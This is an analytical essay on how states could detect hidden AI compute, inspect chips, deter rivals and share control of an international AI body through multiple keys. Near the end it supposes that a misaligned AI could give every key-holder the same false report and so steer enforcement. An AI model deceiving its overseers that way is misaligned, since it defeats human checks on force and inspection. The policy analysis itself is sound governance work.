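A state could build a data centre underground, where agencies would need geophysical sensors to notice the digging, or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers using heat, sound and images to find undersea sites, but it is unclear whether such sites could be large enough for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart suggest finding running sites by looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day, because servers run and need cooling around the clock. Satellites would still be unlikely to tell an AI data centre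 from any other kind.

Supply records are more reliable, because tracking new chips from the factory works however small the clusters become. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and tracking new chips would keep that number from growing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other data-centre parts could reveal hidden sites, and that whistleblowers could be useful even if a project were split among small clusters.

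A rival could also use its own AI to forge sales records or disguise its electricity use. The most robust methods for policing rivals are therefore the ones that depend least on having better AI than anyone else.

### Inspecting chips that the treaty permits

Satellites and spies can show how much a state is investing in chips and power stations, but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors need the state's cooperation to find that out. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install monitoring hardware in each data centre and send sensitive data to a neutral site for confidential tests on equipment both sides had checked.

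The scheme is meant to work even if algorithms improve quickly and training spreads over many small sites. But if the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall 243-fold during those five years. States would need to start building the system well before they needed it.

AI could make inspections less intrusive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the site was following the rules. A human inspector might remember or leak what they saw. An AI inspector could also ease one difficulty of a monopoly, that inspectors can't recognise methods stolen from the joint body unless they know its secrets. It could compare a company's code with those methods and give a yes-or-no answer.

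The host and the joint body would find it hard to agree on whose AI to use. The host would want to check the joint body's model for hidden spying functions, and the joint body would not want to expose its best model or secret methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same conflict for technical safeguards in general, where a rival has to see how a device works before trusting it, but that knowledge makes the device easier to tamper with. The two sides might settle on an older model that both could study. The joint body's lead would then be of little use for inspection.

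Inspectors can watch known chips individually, unlike hidden ones, so a fall in the compute requirement makes monitoring harder but not impossible. Barnett notes that if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, its owner can switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. The owner would lose the income, but the check needs no advanced AI.

### Defending against weaker AI

The joint body could also use its lead to prepare for capabilities that others will soon have. If it has 32 times the compute of a rival whose stock of chips stays constant, then by the earlier formula defenders would have 3.2 years to prepare if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.5 years if they improve tenfold. A leak or an open release could cut that time to months or nothing.

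Pilz and colleagues want governments to require warnings of dangerous capabilities from the largest developers, so that defenders have time to prepare. A developer with more chips can also run more copies of its model, and run them faster, which should help when there is a lot of software to check.

Once a model finds a flaw, the software's owner still has to write a fix, and users have to install it. As the GLM-5.3 and Firefox example showed, attackers can study a published fix and exploit the flaw on computers that have not yet received it. A more capable model at the joint body would find more flaws, but it would not make a hospital update its computers sooner. Part of the head start would be wasted unless governments also improved how updates reach users.

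### Stopping a project

Under the halt proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, states could stop a project without needing more advanced AI. They could take "protective actions" against members and non-members, ranging from sanctions to the use of force. Members would also share intelligence and could call for a challenge inspection within 24 hours. To encourage non-members to join, they would offer benefits such as supervised use of the coalition's chips and technical help for poorer countries.

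This ladder relies on trade, intelligence and armed force, which great powers already have. Better AI might help them find the target and choose a response that did less collateral damage. But a small cluster with no internet connection would be hard to reach without sending someone to the building, however good the AI.

Members also have to act in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that any system of checks depends on how long it takes to discover a violation, how long the violator needs to finish, and whether states can intervene before then. Better algorithms shorten the time the violator needs. The next table shows how long a training run on hidden chips would take if the capability requires 10^26 FLOP when the treaty begins and the project gets every improvement in methods.

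| Years since the treaty began | 10,000 chips, 3 times a year | 10,000 chips, 10 times a year | 1,000 chips, 3 times a year | 1,000 chips, 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 2.5 months | 23 days | 2.1 years | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 26 days | 2 days | 8.5 months | 23 days |
| 3 | 9 days | 6 hours | 2.8 months | 2 days |

Members might notice a project earlier, while it was collecting chips or building a data centre, but they would get no such warning if it used a site that already ran lawful models.

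As training runs get shorter, the milder responses stop working first. Sanctions take months or years to have an effect. If a run lasted only a few days, members would have to either use force on uncertain evidence or do nothing, and once the run ended they would have to search for copies of the trained model.

Governments may also decide not to use a lead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not prevent the Soviet bomb, even though the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack that programme either.

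### Deterrence and the risk that rivals strike first

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at an AI monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival racing for dominance has reason to fear both the project's success and its builders losing control of it. It can start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. No treaty is necessary, because each state only has to recognise that its own projects are vulnerable.

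On this view, a single huge American project would be easy to see from space and to attack, and China would not wait for it to finish. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The builders would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

The argument is strongest against a national project, or against a joint body that leaves out a great power, as Forethought's would if China stayed outside. China would have less reason to attack a body it helped run. But a plan to police rivals increases the danger, because a state that expects to lose its AI programme has a reason to act while the joint body is still weak.

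Defending the joint body well could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better AI surveillance and stronger protection against cyberattacks might make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. But a joint body has to protect its model from theft, and a rival may struggle to tell this security from preparation for dominance.

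Mutual sabotage also needs a visible target, so it works better against large state projects than against small groups. To stop terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on denying them chips and model weights, which becomes harder as AI requires less compute.

A 2026 extension of their scheme would combine deterrence with a joint body. Most frontier compute would be in a few remote sites, and a large minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could vote to switch it off. States able to attack the sites would keep that ability in case somebody captured the organisation. These safeguards would reassure members that they could stop the joint body, but would not help them find chips hidden before the treaty, and those chips would have no off-switch.

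### Authority, capture and errors by the AI

A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not agreed to it. Treaty members that wanted to use force against such a state would have to claim self-defence or get UN Security Council approval, which any permanent member could veto.

Bostrom gives the best argument for acting anyway. If one misuse of a technology could kill billions, a state that refuses to control it puts everyone else at risk, much like a failed state that shelters pirates, and other countries have grounds for complaint. This argument is persuasive against a project that is close to producing a pandemic weapon, but much less so against a rival that is only approaching a capability the joint body already has and intends to keep.

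Advocates of a monopoly hope that an international body would be unable to use its technology for political advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it might lack the physical means to dominate the world, just as an agency with nuclear material but no missiles could not attack anyone. Policing rivals would weaken that safeguard, because the body would need the ability to disable projects in other countries, or close ties to armed forces that could. A state or group of states might capture the body and exclude everyone else from its benefits, which poorer countries would have particular reason to worry about.

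Such a mistake could be permanent. Bostrom points out that a badly run country may lose out to its competitors, and its people can leave or copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton has no competitors, and advanced surveillance could prevent any challenge from within.

The proposed remedy is to divide control. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe research into training runs that could start only if several powers supplied a digital key, much as two people must authorise a nuclear launch. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's system than to their own. The body could also put its data centres where any great power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

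Multiple keys reduce abuse but can block justified action. Suppose three powers hold keys to an enforcement system and decide independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive action and an 80 per cent chance of approving a justified one.

| Keys required | Chance that an abusive action goes ahead | Chance that a justified action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 2.8% | 90% |
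| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. A great power would probably insist on a veto, and the joint body might then fail to act about half the time. Drafters could require every keyholder to approve an attack but fewer to approve an inspection.

Keys are a weaker protection against a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If all the key-holders rely on the same AI for evidence, one false report could persuade them all. To decide independently, the key-holders would need separate detection systems and people able to check the findings without AI. That would take time, which members may not have if a training run lasts only a few days. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI share human values, policing rivals is also a poor first use for the joint body's most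 capable model, since the model would need access to intelligence and perhaps to weapons.

### Whether a monopoly really needs less monitoring

For Emery-Xu and colleagues, the advantage of a monopoly is that monitoring would be less invasive, because inspectors would look for chips gathered in one place instead of examining training runs. Ordinary programming and data analysis could continue outside the monopoly without supervision. In exchange, states would give up some sovereignty.

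This holds only if the joint body controls nearly all the large clusters. But Forethought's proposal would let members train models up to 10^27 FLOP, and companies would still need large data centres to run models for their customers. Inspectors would have to check that no forbidden training took place at those sites, much as they would under a cap.

Efficiency gains remove more of the advantage. If a dangerous capability requires 10,000 chips, inspectors must consider at most about 1,300 large data centres. If 100 chips are enough, Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that they must consider 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, as well as any ordinary building that could hide a container of servers. A monopoly would then need monitoring about as intrusive as a halt would, and eventually something close to the surveillance of individuals that Bostrom describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that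 nobody knows the physical and mathematical limits that will determine whether consumer electronics can ever train a model with that capability.

Their claim is more plausible if members mainly fear that a rival state will overtake them. The joint body can then ignore small clusters and watch only for projects large enough to threaten its lead, which will stay visible for longer.

### Accepting diffusion and building defences

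Governments could instead assume that dangerous capabilities will spread, and focus on limiting the harm. They would not have to find every cluster or claim authority over states outside the treaty. They would still benefit from the joint body's head start, or from a similar lead at private companies.

How well this works depends on whether defence is easier than attack, and the sources disagree about that. Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about software but warn that biology may greatly favour the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Part of the disagreement may be about which computers need protection. A cloud company can update its servers within hours, while a power station's control system may go years without an update.

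In biology, governments can police the physical steps that turn a design into a weapon. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, checking the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, and restricting some advanced instruments. These controls do not depend on how much compute a model needs, so better algorithms would not weaken them directly. But they protect only against weapons that require the restricted materials or equipment, and a capable model might help someone evade them.

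Even imperfect defences make policing more useful. Suppose ten groups start dangerous projects and members have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 60 per cent. If defences also prevented catastrophe in nine out of ten cases where a project got through, the chance of avoiding any catastrophe would rise to 95 per cent. To reach the same figure by policing alone, members would need a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each project.
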